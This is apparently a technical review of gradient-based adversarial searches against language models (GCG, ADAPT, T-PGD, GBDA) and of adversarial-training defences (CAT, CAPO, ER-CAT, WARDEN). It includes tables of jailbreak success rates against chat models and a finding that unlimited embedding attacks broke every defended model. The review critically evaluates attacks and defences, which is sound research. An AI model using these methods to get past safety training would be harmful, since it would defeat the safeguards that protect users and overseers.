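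GCG's results depended heavily on chance. When it was run several times from the same prompt, the final activations differed by a median of 20% of the strongest activation known from ordinary text. The starting point also mattered, and model-generated text was a better start than random tokens in 62% of comparisons.

Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT to reduce this dependence. It begins with a beam search, which extends many short texts with likely tokens and keeps the most promising ones. It then mixes GCG's swaps with swaps that are likely under the model, and keeps several groups of prompts separate so that one early success doesn't displace the others. ADAPT reached a higher activation than GCG on 70% of the features. It also beat BEAST, a beam search that needs no gradients, on 84%, and EPO, a version of GCG that also rewards fluent text, on 79%. The comparison is somewhat unfair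 to EPO, because EPO explores variations of similar prompts, while GCG's result was the best of six independent attempts.

ADAPT can also search for two features at once. When the targets were a feature for the Marvel films and one for magnets, it found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark.

GCG doesn't require its prompts to be readable, and they usually mix languages, punctuation and fragments of words. *ContextBench* (2025) reports that searches that use gradients activate features strongly but produce unnatural text, while asking a language model to write the prompt produces fluent text that activates features weakly. One of the paper's methods improves this trade-off by keeping the tokens that activate the feature most and having another model rewrite the words around them.

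Fluent text isn't necessarily more informative. When Cardoso and colleagues added a fluency penalty to GCG, stronger penalties lowered the activations. A moderate penalty made no significant difference to how clearly human raters could see the feature's pattern in the prompt. Prompts with stronger activations tended to show the pattern more clearly (r = 0.645 for GCG), and ADAPT's prompts got the best ratings. One weakness of this evidence is that Cardoso and colleagues wrote the explanations the raters worked from, and one of them was also one of the three raters.

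### Optimising a mixture of tokens

A swap search can only jump from one token to another. To move gradually, we can replace the one-hot vector at each position with a list of probabilities, one per token, and feed the model the average of the token embeddings weighted by those probabilities. These lists form a simplex, the set of all non-negative weights that add up to 1, and its corners are the single tokens.

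There are two common ways to stay on the simplex. *GPT, But Backwards* (2025), which tries to recover the exact input behind a model's output, optimises unrestricted numbers and converts them into probabilities with a softmax. The numbers all start at zero, so every token is equally likely at first. The other way is an exponentiated gradient step, which multiplies each token's probability by e^(ηg) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Here g is the derivative of the score with respect to that probability, and η is a step size. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) derives this rule, for weights unrelated to text, as the best step under a linear approximation with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old weights.

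If the first position of "fine plot" is half "fine" and half "plot", the derivative is 0 for "fine" and −3.5 for "plot". With η = 0.1, the step multiplies the weight of "plot" by 0.70, and after rescaling, its share falls from 50% to 41%.

Repeating such steps leads to a mixture of 69% "fine" and 31% "plot". Followed by "plot", this mixture has an S of 0.49, a clear error. But "fine plot" has an S of −0.35 and "plot plot" has −3.85, so neither token causes an error on its own. The mixture causes one because S peaks partway along the line from "fine" to "plot", as the swap scores showed. No word lies at that peak, and picking the most probable token gives back "fine".

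An entropy penalty lowers the score of such mixtures. Entropy is 0 for a single token and grows as the probabilities spread out. The mixture above has an entropy of 0.62 and raises S by 0.84 compared with "fine plot". Subtracting twice the entropy from the score turns this advantage into a disadvantage of 0.39, so plain "fine" scores higher. The penalty therefore closes the gap between what the search optimises and what it returns, but it can't produce an adversarial word where none exists.

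The penalty can also trap the search. Entropy rises infinitely steeply as we leave a corner of the simplex, where one token has all the probability, so any positive penalty makes every corner a local optimum. A strong penalty early in the search can therefore make it settle on whichever token has the most probability at that point, which is a reason to increase the penalty gradually. *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex* (2026) analyzes the opposite case, in which the objective rewards entropy. The optimum is then the ordinary softmax distribution, which gives every token some probability, and the weight on entropy acts as the temperature.

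A search can also discourage mixtures by scoring samples. If it draws "plot" with probability t and "fine" otherwise, the average change in S is −3.5t. This is highest at t = 0, so a mixture has no advantage. More generally, when the search draws the token at each position independently, the average score is linear in the probabilities at any one position, so some single token there always scores at least as well as a mixture.

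Gradients can't pass through sampling, because each sample is a discrete choice of token. *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers* (2021) presents a method called GBDA that avoids this problem with the Gumbel-softmax. GBDA adds random Gumbel noise to the logarithm of each token's probability. Choosing the token with the largest sum would be equivalent to sampling from the distribution. GBDA instead divides the sums by a temperature T and applies a softmax, which gives a smooth approximation of that choice.

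If "fine" leads "plot" by 0.5 after the noise is added, its weight is 0.62 at T = 1 and 0.993 at T = 0.1. A low temperature keeps the search close to real tokens, but it makes the gradient erratic. When T falls from 1 to 0.1, the rate at which the weight changes with the lead drops from 0.24 to 0.07 in this case, but grows from 0.25 to 2.5 for an exact tie. At low temperatures, most draws therefore produce small gradients, while a few produce excessively large ones.

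The use of the Gumbel-softmax against text classifiers goes back at least to *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018), which paired it with a greedy search. Changing five characters with the greedy version reduced a character-based network's accuracy to that of random guessing. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) adds terms to the objective that keep the altered text similar in length and appearance to the original, and samples the final tokens from the optimised distribution. Even a well-optimised distribution can yield a bad draw, so it is sensible to draw several texts and run the model on each.

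### Decoding perturbed vectors with a word predictor

In *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023) keep the perturbation in embedding space but replace rounding with a decoder that has learned which words fit together. Their method, T-PGD, uses BERT, which was trained to fill in hidden words. BERT's word predictor turns the vector at each position into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

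T-PGD perturbs the embeddings of a text with PGD and runs them through most of BERT's layers. The word predictor then converts the resulting vectors into text. If this text is new and closer to the original than earlier candidates, T-PGD submits it to the target classifier. If the classifier still gives the right label, the search continues from the perturbed vectors. Small steps can therefore add up until a word changes, whereas restarting from the embeddings of the decoded words would erase them each time. A filter removes texts that replace a word with its opposite.

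The objective also includes a term that rewards the word predictor for reproducing the original sentence. Removing this term raised T-PGD's success rate against BERT on film reviews from 97% to 100%, but made the altered texts far less natural.

The gradient comes from the attacker's own copy of BERT, and the target only returns labels. On short film reviews classified by XLNet, another language model, Yuan and colleagues report:

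| Method | Success | Similarity to original | Rise in perplexity | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack (word replacement) | 97.3% | 0.84 | 384 | 23.8% | 67 |
| GBDA (mixing tokens) | 56.6% | 0.64 | 28 | 45.0% | 103 |
| T-PGD (word predictor) | 97.3% | 0.91 | 335 | 14.8% | 211 |

Across three datasets and four target models, T-PGD succeeded on 94% to 99% of the texts and GBDA on 54% to 78%. The GBDA figures come from a competitor's test, in which GBDA could not use the target's own gradients as it was designed to. GBDA's texts are the most fluent in the table but the least similar in meaning to the originals.

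The similarity scores, which come from another neural network, also make T-PGD look better than it is. Three people labelled 100 original reviews, 100 altered by T-PGD and 100 altered by BERT-Attack. They agreed with the correct label for 92% of the originals, 68% of T-PGD's texts and 48% of BERT-Attack's. With two possible labels, guessing would give 50%. So readers disagreed with the supposedly correct label for about a third of T-PGD's texts, and many of the classifier's "errors" on those texts may be correct answers. The judges also rated the altered texts 3.5 out of 5 for grammar and fluency, compared with 4.6 for the originals.

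When Yuan and colleagues replaced the gradient perturbations with random noise of the same mean and variance, the method still succeeded on 47% to 57% of the film reviews. Using the gradient roughly doubled that rate. The successes with noise came from the word predictor's own rewording and from trying many versions.

### The cost of searching the whole vocabulary

Turning a vector into a token means comparing it with every embedding in the vocabulary. With V tokens and d coordinates, that takes V × d multiplications per position and step. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens and 768 coordinates, so the total is about 39 million.

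*K-PGD*, an anonymous submission to a 2026 conference, reduces the number of comparisons by clustering the embeddings in advance. The search compares the perturbed vector with each cluster's centre, then with only the tokens in the few closest clusters. If it searches five of 1,024 clusters, it needs about 1,270 comparisons per vector for GPT-2 instead of 50,257.

The nearest token may be in a cluster that the search skipped. *K-PGD* bounds this error with each cluster's radius R, the largest distance from its centre to a member. If all vectors have length 1 and the perturbed vector has a cosine of c with the centre, then the perturbed vector's cosine with any member lies between c − R and c + R. The search can safely skip a cluster if c + R is below the cosine of the best token found so far.

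This guarantee is useful only if the clusters are tight, but Jia and colleagues found that most token embeddings are almost perpendicular to one another. For 49 mutually perpendicular vectors, about as many as one of the 1,024 clusters would hold, the radius is 1.31. Cosines lie between −1 and 1, so a margin of 1.31 rules out very little. Real clusters contain related tokens and will be tighter, but probably not tight enough for the bound to exclude most of the vocabulary.

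The measured speedups are also unconvincing. Clustering made an iteration faster at seven of the eleven settings in the published comparison and slower at four. With 2¹⁰ clusters, the time per iteration fell from 0.145 to 0.070 seconds, but with 2¹⁶ it rose from 0.177 to 0.750. At 2¹⁶ and the four settings above it, the specified number of clusters exceeds the number of tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. The version without clusters should take the same time at every setting, yet its time varied between 0.09 and 1.14 seconds. Its success rate also varied, from 62% to 93%, and the clustered version's was higher at every setting. There is no obvious reason for an approximate search to succeed more often than an exact one, so something else probably differed between the two versions.

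The potential gain also shrinks as models grow. The full comparison takes nearly half as many multiplications as a forward pass over the same token in the smallest GPT-2, but about half a percent as many in Llama 3.1 405B.

### How success grows with computation

Howe and colleagues measured how much running a search for longer improves its results. They trained Pythia and Qwen2.5 models as classifiers for tasks including spam detection. They then used GCG to add ten tokens to the end of each email, adjusting the tokens separately for each one. They counted an attack as a success only if the classifier had labelled the email correctly without the added tokens. They checked a sample by hand to confirm that the tokens hadn't changed the correct label.

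Success rose smoothly with computation across models and attacks. The curves are roughly straight lines when we plot the log-odds of success against the logarithm of the computation κ:

log₁₀(ρ/(1 − ρ)) = a log₁₀ κ + b

Here ρ is the success rate, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. Doubling the computation multiplies the odds of success by 2ᵃ. If a were 1, doubling the computation would raise a success rate of 10% to 18%, or 50% to 67%. When success is rare, the formula is close to a power law, so there is no threshold of computation below which the success rate drops to zero.

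On the spam task, GCG reached a 50% success rate against Pythia with one millionth of the computation used to pretrain the model. This is about as much as a forward pass over 900,000 tokens, or 3,000 emails of 300 tokens each. A short round of adversarial training on texts produced by GCG cut the success rate to below 10% with the same amount of search computation. More search still raised the success rate after this training.

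Size alone did not reliably protect a model from attack. On the spam task, a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. On the film review task, ten steps of GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computation needed for attack and defence. At every model size they studied, when a developer doubled the computation for adversarial training, the attacker could keep a success rate of 2% by less than doubling the computation for the search. The attacker's advantage shrank as models grew, and the researchers suggest that the developer could eventually gain the advantage, though this is an extrapolation from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

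### The odd text that searches produce

In one of the spam examples, the text GCG added to a routine message about a failed download included the words "debtors", "rheumatoid" and "bijection". Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied such text more systematically in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*. They started with ordinary prompts such as "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" and used GCG to find other prompts that a model would continue in a similar way. They did this for 17 open models and a small one they trained on children's stories with whole words as tokens.

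A single token usually had most of the effect on the model's predictions. In the optimised counterpart of the sentence about Tom, removing the final full stop changed the predictions by 16.2 on their scale, while removing the next most important token changed them by only 2.8. But the original sentence also depended most on its full stop (14.8), followed by "Tom" (7.7), and ordinary prompts relied on punctuation and nouns in much the same way as optimised ones. As Melamed and colleagues note, Rakotonirina and colleagues likewise found in 2024 that optimised prompts rely heavily on the last token and contain several filler tokens with no effect on the output.

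Optimised prompts use tokens that were rarer in the training data than those in ordinary prompts, and they use them more evenly. On a scale where 1 means that all tokens occur equally often, optimised prompts for Pythia scored 0.93 and ordinary ones 0.80. Melamed and colleagues suggest that models learn less about rare tokens, which may give the search a stronger signal. They don't rule out the simpler explanation that most tokens in a vocabulary are rare, so a search that draws from hundreds of candidates at each position will often pick rare ones even if the gradient doesn't favour them.

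A simple classifier could also tell optimised prompts from ordinary ones using a few of the model's activations. It did little better than chance at telling ordinary prompts from randomly generated ones, which would be surprising if it were detecting odd text in general. Switching off the activations that distinguished optimised prompts did about as much damage to ordinary prompts as to optimised ones, so the optimised prompts don't seem to depend on a separate mechanism.

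A successful search also does not have to produce gibberish. BEAST builds its additions from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability. In a sample of 21 texts, Howe and colleagues found that BEAST raised the average perplexity of nine and the highest perplexity within the text of only two. A filter that rejects unpredictable text would have either missed most of the 21 or blocked many ordinary messages.

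### Robust model or weak search?

When a search finds no adversarial text, either none exists within the rules or the search missed it. For "fine film" we could check all 16 permitted texts. But ten free tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary allow about 10⁴⁷ texts, and a search tests a few thousand.

Two studies give direct evidence that current searches miss texts that exist. Cardoso and colleagues knew from ordinary text that each feature could be strongly activated, but for many features ADAPT found a prompt that did so and GCG didn't. In Melamed and colleagues' task, the original prompt is a known answer because it matches itself perfectly. Yet for one Qwen2.5 model, only 532 of 1,200 searches got within the study's fairly loose threshold after up to 500 steps. The optimised prompts could differ in length from the originals, so an exact copy wasn't always possible, but the original plus a few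 filler tokens would probably have come close. The 668 failures therefore reflect the limits of the search more than the properties of the model.

Problems with known answers are a good way to calibrate a search before using it to judge robustness. Recovering a hidden input, the task in *GPT, But Backwards*, is a natural test. If a search can't recover an input that certainly exists, its failure to find an adversarial text is weak evidence that there is none. A search that passes can still fail on a particular classifier, for example because the classifier is overconfident, which Raina and colleagues showed can hide the gradient.

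A model's resistance to one kind of change at one budget is also weak evidence that it will resist other kinds or budgets. The large Pythia model resisted more than 80% of attacks on film reviews when GCG ran for ten steps, but Howe and colleagues ran up to 128 steps in other experiments. They also took spam classifiers that had learned to resist tokens at the end of an email and attacked them with tokens placed elsewhere. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the tokens came nine tenths of the way through the text, but no model resisted reliably when they came at the beginning.

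## What training on embedding perturbations does for robustness to text

Howe and colleagues made their spam classifiers harder to attack by training them on texts that GCG had produced. Embedding perturbations take much less compute to generate, but most perturbed vectors don't match any text, so it isn't obvious why training on them should protect a model against inputs that people can type.

### The inner and outer steps

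Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst permitted perturbation:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖r‖ ≤ ε of L(s + r, y; θ) ]

Here s is the embedded input, y is the correct label, and E is the average over the training examples. Training alternates between two steps. The inner step searches for the perturbation r that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer step then changes the weights to lower the loss at s + r, holding r fixed.

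For "fine film", with a budget of 0.5 on the first word, the inner step finds (0.387, 0.316), where S is 0.041 and the label is wrong. Suppose the outer step can change only the constant term in S, which starts at −1. The derivative of the loss with respect to this constant is the probability of "unfavourable", 0.51, so one step with a learning rate of 0.2 lowers the constant to about −1.1. The highest S within 0.5 of "fine" is then −0.06, so every vector in that ball gets the right label.

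Part of the answer to the puzzle may be that all reviews share the same constant, so the step also lowers S for texts far outside the ball. "Okay plot" moves from −0.24 to −0.34, further from an error, although no perturbation came near "plot". But "dull film", which should be unfavourable, falls from 1.1 to 1.0. If we repeated the step on favourable reviews alone, the classifier would eventually label "dull film" favourable too. A classifier that labels everything favourable resists every attack on favourable reviews, so a robustness figure means little without a measure of usefulness.

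### A regulariser, not a defence

In 2016, Miyato and colleagues trained text classifiers on embedding perturbations. They proposed the method "exclusively as a means of regularizing a text classifier", which means making it more accurate on ordinary texts it hasn't seen. They did not claim that the training protects classifiers from attackers, because they reasoned that a perturbed embedding matches no word and that an attacker presumably can't reach the embedding layer.

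Virtual adversarial training lowered the error rate on IMDB film reviews from 7.39% to 5.91%, and Sato and colleagues later got 5.69% with their own implementation. Every adversarial method beat every version that used random noise, so the direction of the perturbations mattered.

Training on adversarial perturbations also changed the embeddings. In the models trained without perturbations or with random noise, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good", which Miyato and colleagues attribute to pretraining as a language model. Such neighbours are also a problem for robustness, because training on perturbations within a ball around "good" that contains "bad" would teach the classifier to ignore the difference between them.

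### Continuous adversarial training

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024) tested whether training against embedding perturbations also protects models from text attacks. Its method, CAT, has an inner step that perturbs the embeddings of requests a chat model should refuse, making a harmful reply more likely. The outer step then trains the model to make a fixed refusal more likely and the harmful reply less likely. A third loss term trains the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful. A variant, CAPO, doesn't need ordinary conversations because its loss penalises the model for moving too far from the original.

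The tests used 40 harmful requests and three text attacks. GCG adds tokens to the request, while AutoDAN and PAIR produce more varied and more natural rewordings. The table shows how often each attack succeeded, how many of 40 harmless requests the model answered, and its score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality:

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless requests answered | MT-Bench |
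|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Original | 25% | 12.5% | 40% | 97.5% | 8.1 |
| | CAT | 5% | 2.5% | 40% | 65% | 7.4 |
| | CAPO | 0% | 0% | 0% | 90% | 7.5 |
| Gemma-2B | Original | 70% | 12.5% | 27.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
| | CAT | 5% | 5% | 15% | 100% | 4.6 |
| | CAPO | 17.5% | 5% | 12.5% | 100% | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 87.5% | 65% | 90% | 100% | 6.7 |
| | CAT | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 100% | 5.8 |
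| Llama-2-7B | Original | 42.5% | 10% | 0% | 97.5% | 6.3 |
| | CAT | 5% | 0% | 0% | 95% | 6.0 |

Training on vectors that match no text protected these models against text attacks, but unevenly. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Mistral-7B by 70 percentage points but PAIR's by only 12.5, and it didn't reduce PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-Mini.

The perturbations were essential to the improvement, since GCG's success rate changed by at most 2.5 points (one request) when the researchers trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with a similar loss but no perturbations. Using a single gradient step per perturbation lowered GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 points, compared with 52.5 points for ten steps. The researchers didn't test random noise of the same size, so their experiments, unlike those of Miyato and colleagues, don't show how much the direction of the perturbations mattered.

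Some of the protection came from refusing requests because of their phrasing. Most of the harmful training requests are commands such as "Tell me ...", and the researchers noticed that their models refused requests phrased this way but accepted the same requests when they began with "Could you please ...". An earlier model, trained on texts from GCG, had the same fault more severely. GCG never succeeded against it, but it answered only 42.5% of the harmless requests and refused even "Tell me a story".

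### What a robust region covers

If a model gives the right answer at every point in a region of embedding space, it gives the right answer for every token whose vector lies in that region, but not necessarily for tokens outside it. For example, a ball of radius 0.5 around "fine" just reaches "okay" but does not include "dull", which is 1.41 away.

In a large language model, the ball of radius ε around a token's embedding usually contains no other token's embedding. CAT sets ε at 0.05 to 0.1 times the average length of the model's token embeddings for most models. For two models, its text gives 0.1 but a table gives 0.3. Jia and colleagues' measurements imply that most token embeddings are about 1.41 times their length apart, so even a ball of radius 0.3 would exclude nearly all other tokens. GCG also adds tokens to the end of the request, and balls around the existing tokens don't cover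 these additional tokens.

Coverage therefore can't explain the drop in GCG's success, so the protection has to come from the shared weights, as it did for "okay plot". A plausible mechanism, which the experiments don't test, is that embedding attacks and text attacks both have to push the model's later layers towards the harmful reply, and that training makes these layers resist the push wherever it starts.

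To cover a word's synonyms, training can use a region that fits them better than a ball does. Suppose the vocabulary also contained "decent" at (−1, 1), exactly as far from "fine" as "dull" is. A ball large enough to reach "decent" would also reach "dull", and training would then push the classifier to label "dull film" favourable. The triangle with corners at "fine", "okay" and "decent" contains all three synonyms but excludes "dull" and the direction (2, 1), where the classifier is most vulnerable but no synonym lies. The original classifier already classifies every point in the triangle correctly, although it makes errors inside the ball of radius 0.5.

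A region like this also covers many texts at once. Ten words with five options each make nearly 10 million texts, and a model is robust to all of them if it is robust when each word moves anywhere within its own region. However, the protection depends on the quality of the synonym list, and a synonym may not fit every context. For example, "decent" can't replace "fine" in a sentence about a parking fine. Neither this region nor a ball covers added or deleted words.

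Adversarial training shows only that the model withstood the perturbations the inner step found. A better search might find worse ones, so the training doesn't prove that the model is robust throughout any region. Goyal and colleagues therefore list certification as a separate kind of defence. A certificate is a proof, usually derived from an upper bound on the score, that no point in the region causes an error.

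The original toy classifier has a simple certificate. The −x² term can only lower S, so S is at most −0.9 + 2x + y, which stays below 0 for every shift of "fine" shorter than 0.402. The smallest shift that causes an error has length 0.474. Shifts between these two lengths are harmless, but this bound is too loose to prove it. In a deep network, each layer can loosen the bound further, so the certified region may be much smaller than the region in which the model is robust.

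### A theory based on in-context learning

Fu and Wang answer the puzzle for a simplified model. They study in-context learning, where a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains N solved examples, pairs (x, y) with y = w · x, and a query x for which the model must predict y. The vector w changes from prompt to prompt. The model is a one-layer transformer without the usual nonlinear functions, and an embedding matrix W converts each x into a vector.

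During training, an attacker can shift the embedding of every example by up to ε. In the test, the attacker instead changes the original x of the last M examples by up to ρ each, to imitate an attack that adds text at the end of a prompt. Fu and Wang prove that the error under this second attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) × Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where the σᵢ are the singular values of W, σ_min is the smallest, and O hides constants. For a given W, a larger ε in training lowers the bound, and Fu and Wang conclude that this clearly explains why CAT works.

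The proof assumes that the inputs follow a normal distribution, the weights start from a particular form, the embeddings have no more coordinates than the inputs, and training minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss instead of the loss itself. The most important simplification is that x is continuous. A small change to x then causes a small change to its embedding, so a test attack with small enough ρ stays inside the region used for training. Real tokens are isolated points, and the theory leaves out the jumps between them that make the result puzzling.

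A one-dimensional case shows how ε takes effect. Suppose x has variance 1, the prompt has many examples, and W is a single number w. By Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model then multiplies the correct answer by

k = w²/(w² + ε²)

With w = 1, k is 1 without perturbations, 0.8 at ε = 0.5, 0.5 at ε = 1 and 0.1 at ε = 3. Training with perturbations protects the model because altering an example then moves the prediction only k times as far as it would have without them. But it also shrinks the answers to unaltered prompts by the same factor.

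The bound shows that a large ε limits the damage an attacker can do, but not that the model remains useful. In the proof, the O(1) term equals the average value of y², so the bound never falls below twice the error of a model that ignores its prompt and always answers 0.

The derivation also has a gap. When Fu and Wang find the best weights, they treat a term that contains W as constant, although training can change W. In the one-dimensional case, the lowest loss for a given w is 2ε²/(w² + ε²), which keeps falling as w grows. Training could therefore make the perturbations insignificant by enlarging the embeddings. Miyato and colleagues prevented the same problem by normalising the embeddings.

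The 2024 experiments also leave the effect of ε unclear. The main text of *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* says that a larger ε made Gemma more robust and less useful, but the appendix describes the opposite trend.

### Evening out the singular values

The bound also suggests penalizing the spread of the singular values of the embedding matrix W during training, which Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, does. For example, if W has singular values of 2 and 0.5 and ε is 1, the fraction in the bound is about 15. If both values were 1.25, their average, the fraction would be about 1.4.

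They trained six chat models and attacked them with 100 harmful requests, making five attempts per attack prompt. The table gives the success rate averaged over six text attacks. It also gives the win rate, a measure of how often a judging model prefers the chat model's answers to those of an older reference model, where 50% means equal quality:

| Model | Attack success: original | CAT | ER-CAT | Win rate: original | CAT | ER-CAT |
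|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1% | 7.6% | 10.9% | 76.9% | 36.7% | 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 4.9% | 5.8% | 91.0% | 15.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2% | 12.4% | 5.7% | 86.7% | 67.5% | 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5% | 2.1% | 2.5% | 86.0% | 45.7% | 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8% | 12.5% | 9.0% | 91.1% | 77.1% | 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 64.0% | 41.8% | 40.4% |

Both methods protected all six models but made them less useful. The largest drop was in Mistral-7B, whose win rate fell from 91% to 16% under CAT.

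Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT offers a better trade-off between protection and usefulness than CAT, and it does on four models. Vicuna and Mistral kept much more usefulness but had slightly less protection, while Llama-2 and Qwen gained protection and lost a little usefulness. On Gemma, ER-CAT was slightly worse on both measures. On Llama-3.1, it gave no more protection than CAT and lost another 16 points of win rate. It also lengthened training by 9% to 36%.

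Even the gains may not come from the penalty, because Fu and Wang also gave the adversarial part of the loss a lower weight in ER-CAT (0.1) than in CAT (0.5), and the lower weight could by itself preserve usefulness. They were surprised to find that raising the strength of the penalty from 0.2 to 1.0 made little difference, which they attribute to the way their optimiser rescales gradients. They don't report a run with the lower weight and no penalty, which would show whether the penalty has any effect.

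### Giving hard examples more weight

Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leave the perturbations as they are and change how training combines the resulting losses. CAT and CAPO take a plain average, in which a few examples that still fool the model can disappear among many that don't. Zhang and colleagues' method, WARDEN, minimises the worst average that any reweighting of the examples could produce, provided the new weights stay within a set Kullback–Leibler divergence c of equal weights. This objective works out as

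λc + τ log( average of exp(Lᵢ/τ) ), with τ = λ + κ

where Lᵢ is the loss on example i, κ is a small constant that keeps τ above 0, and λ controls the strength of the reweighting. In the outer step, each example then counts in proportion to exp(Lᵢ/τ). For losses of 0.1, 0.2 and 2, the weights are 11%, 13% and 76% at τ = 1 but 31%, 31% and 38% at τ = 10. WARDEN either learns λ along with the model or recomputes the best λ for every batch.

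The table shows the results with recomputed λ. Attack success is the average over plain harmful requests, jailbreak prompts written by people, AutoDAN and GCG:

| Model | Base method | Attack success: original | Base method | With WARDEN | Harmless requests answered: base method | With WARDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 85.6% | 7.5% | 6.3% | 90% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO | 85.6% | 22.6% | 12.1% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
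| Mistral-7B | CAT | 85.0% | 10.0% | 5.8% | 100% | 95% |
| | CAPO | 85.0% | 44.1% | 20.6% | 97.5% | 95% |
| Llama-2-7B | CAT | 11.3% | 10.6% | 6.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| | CAPO | 11.3% | 0% | 0.1% | 85% | 97.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | CAT | 5.0% | 6.3% | 4.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best result is for CAPO on Mistral-7B, where WARDEN halved the attack success rate and the model still answered almost as many harmless requests as before. On Zephyr-7B, WARDEN also nearly halved the rate, but the model refused more than half of the harmless requests. Learning λ had a similar side effect on Llama-3-8B, where attack success fell to 0% but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 100% to 65%.

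This damage hardly shows up in tests of knowledge. Zephyr's MMLU score fell only from 58.2% to 56.5%. As *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* points out, such tests are normally run without the chat format, and a model can do well without that format even if it refuses most requests in chat.

The smaller differences in the table may be noise, because the test set has only 40 harmful requests. Training runs also seem to vary. With λ fixed at 5, CAPO on Mistral had a success rate of 53.6%, worse than the 44.1% with no reweighting. Zhang and colleagues also tuned WARDEN's settings for each model but left those of the base methods unchanged, which favours WARDEN.

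Estimates of CAT's effect vary even more. The 2024 paper reports that GCG's success rate against Llama-2-7B fell from 42.5% to 5% after CAT, while Fu and Wang report a fall from 41% to 23.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured 32.5% before training, 32.5% after their own run of CAT and 30% for a released CAT model. The studies used different test requests and settings, so the drop reported in any one of them is weak evidence of how much CAT would protect a model in another setting.

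### Embedding attacks as a test of robustness

Because embedding attacks take so little compute, developers would like to use them for testing as well as for training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* supports this use by reporting a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. The reported p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation comes from only four models, all of them versions of Gemma-2B trained with CAPO. This is some evidence that an embedding attack can rank versions of one model during development, but not that it can compare different models or different defences.

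The objection is that such a test penalises models for inputs that nobody can send. The original toy classifier fails at a shift of length 0.474, yet none of the harmless rewordings of "fine film" makes it fail. A developer who rejected it for failing within 0.5 would reject a classifier that handles all of these texts correctly. A model can also pass the test because it is right throughout a small ball around the original embedding, but still fail on an added word or a synonym whose embedding is far away.

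The result also depends largely on the size limit. With no limit, embedding attacks broke every model in the 2024 study, including those trained with CAT and CAPO. An unlimited attack therefore can't be used to rank defences, but it is useful for checking the attack itself. If an unlimited attack fails, the gradients are probably uninformative, as in Raina and colleagues' overconfident classifier.

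The right view depends on what an attacker can send. If users can only type text, Miyato and colleagues' reasoning applies, and a failure under an embedding attack is a reason to run text attacks, not a vulnerability in itself. The same is true when a company puts an open-weight model behind a text box, since attackers still have to find text that works.

If a server accepts embeddings as input, an attacker can perturb them directly. A test that limits the size of the perturbation is then informative only if the server enforces that limit, for example by rejecting vectors that are more than ε away from every token embedding.

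The unlimited attack is the realistic test when people run an open-weight model themselves, and none of the trained models passed it. A low attack success rate within a small ε would give the developer of such a model false confidence, especially since anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to undo the protection.
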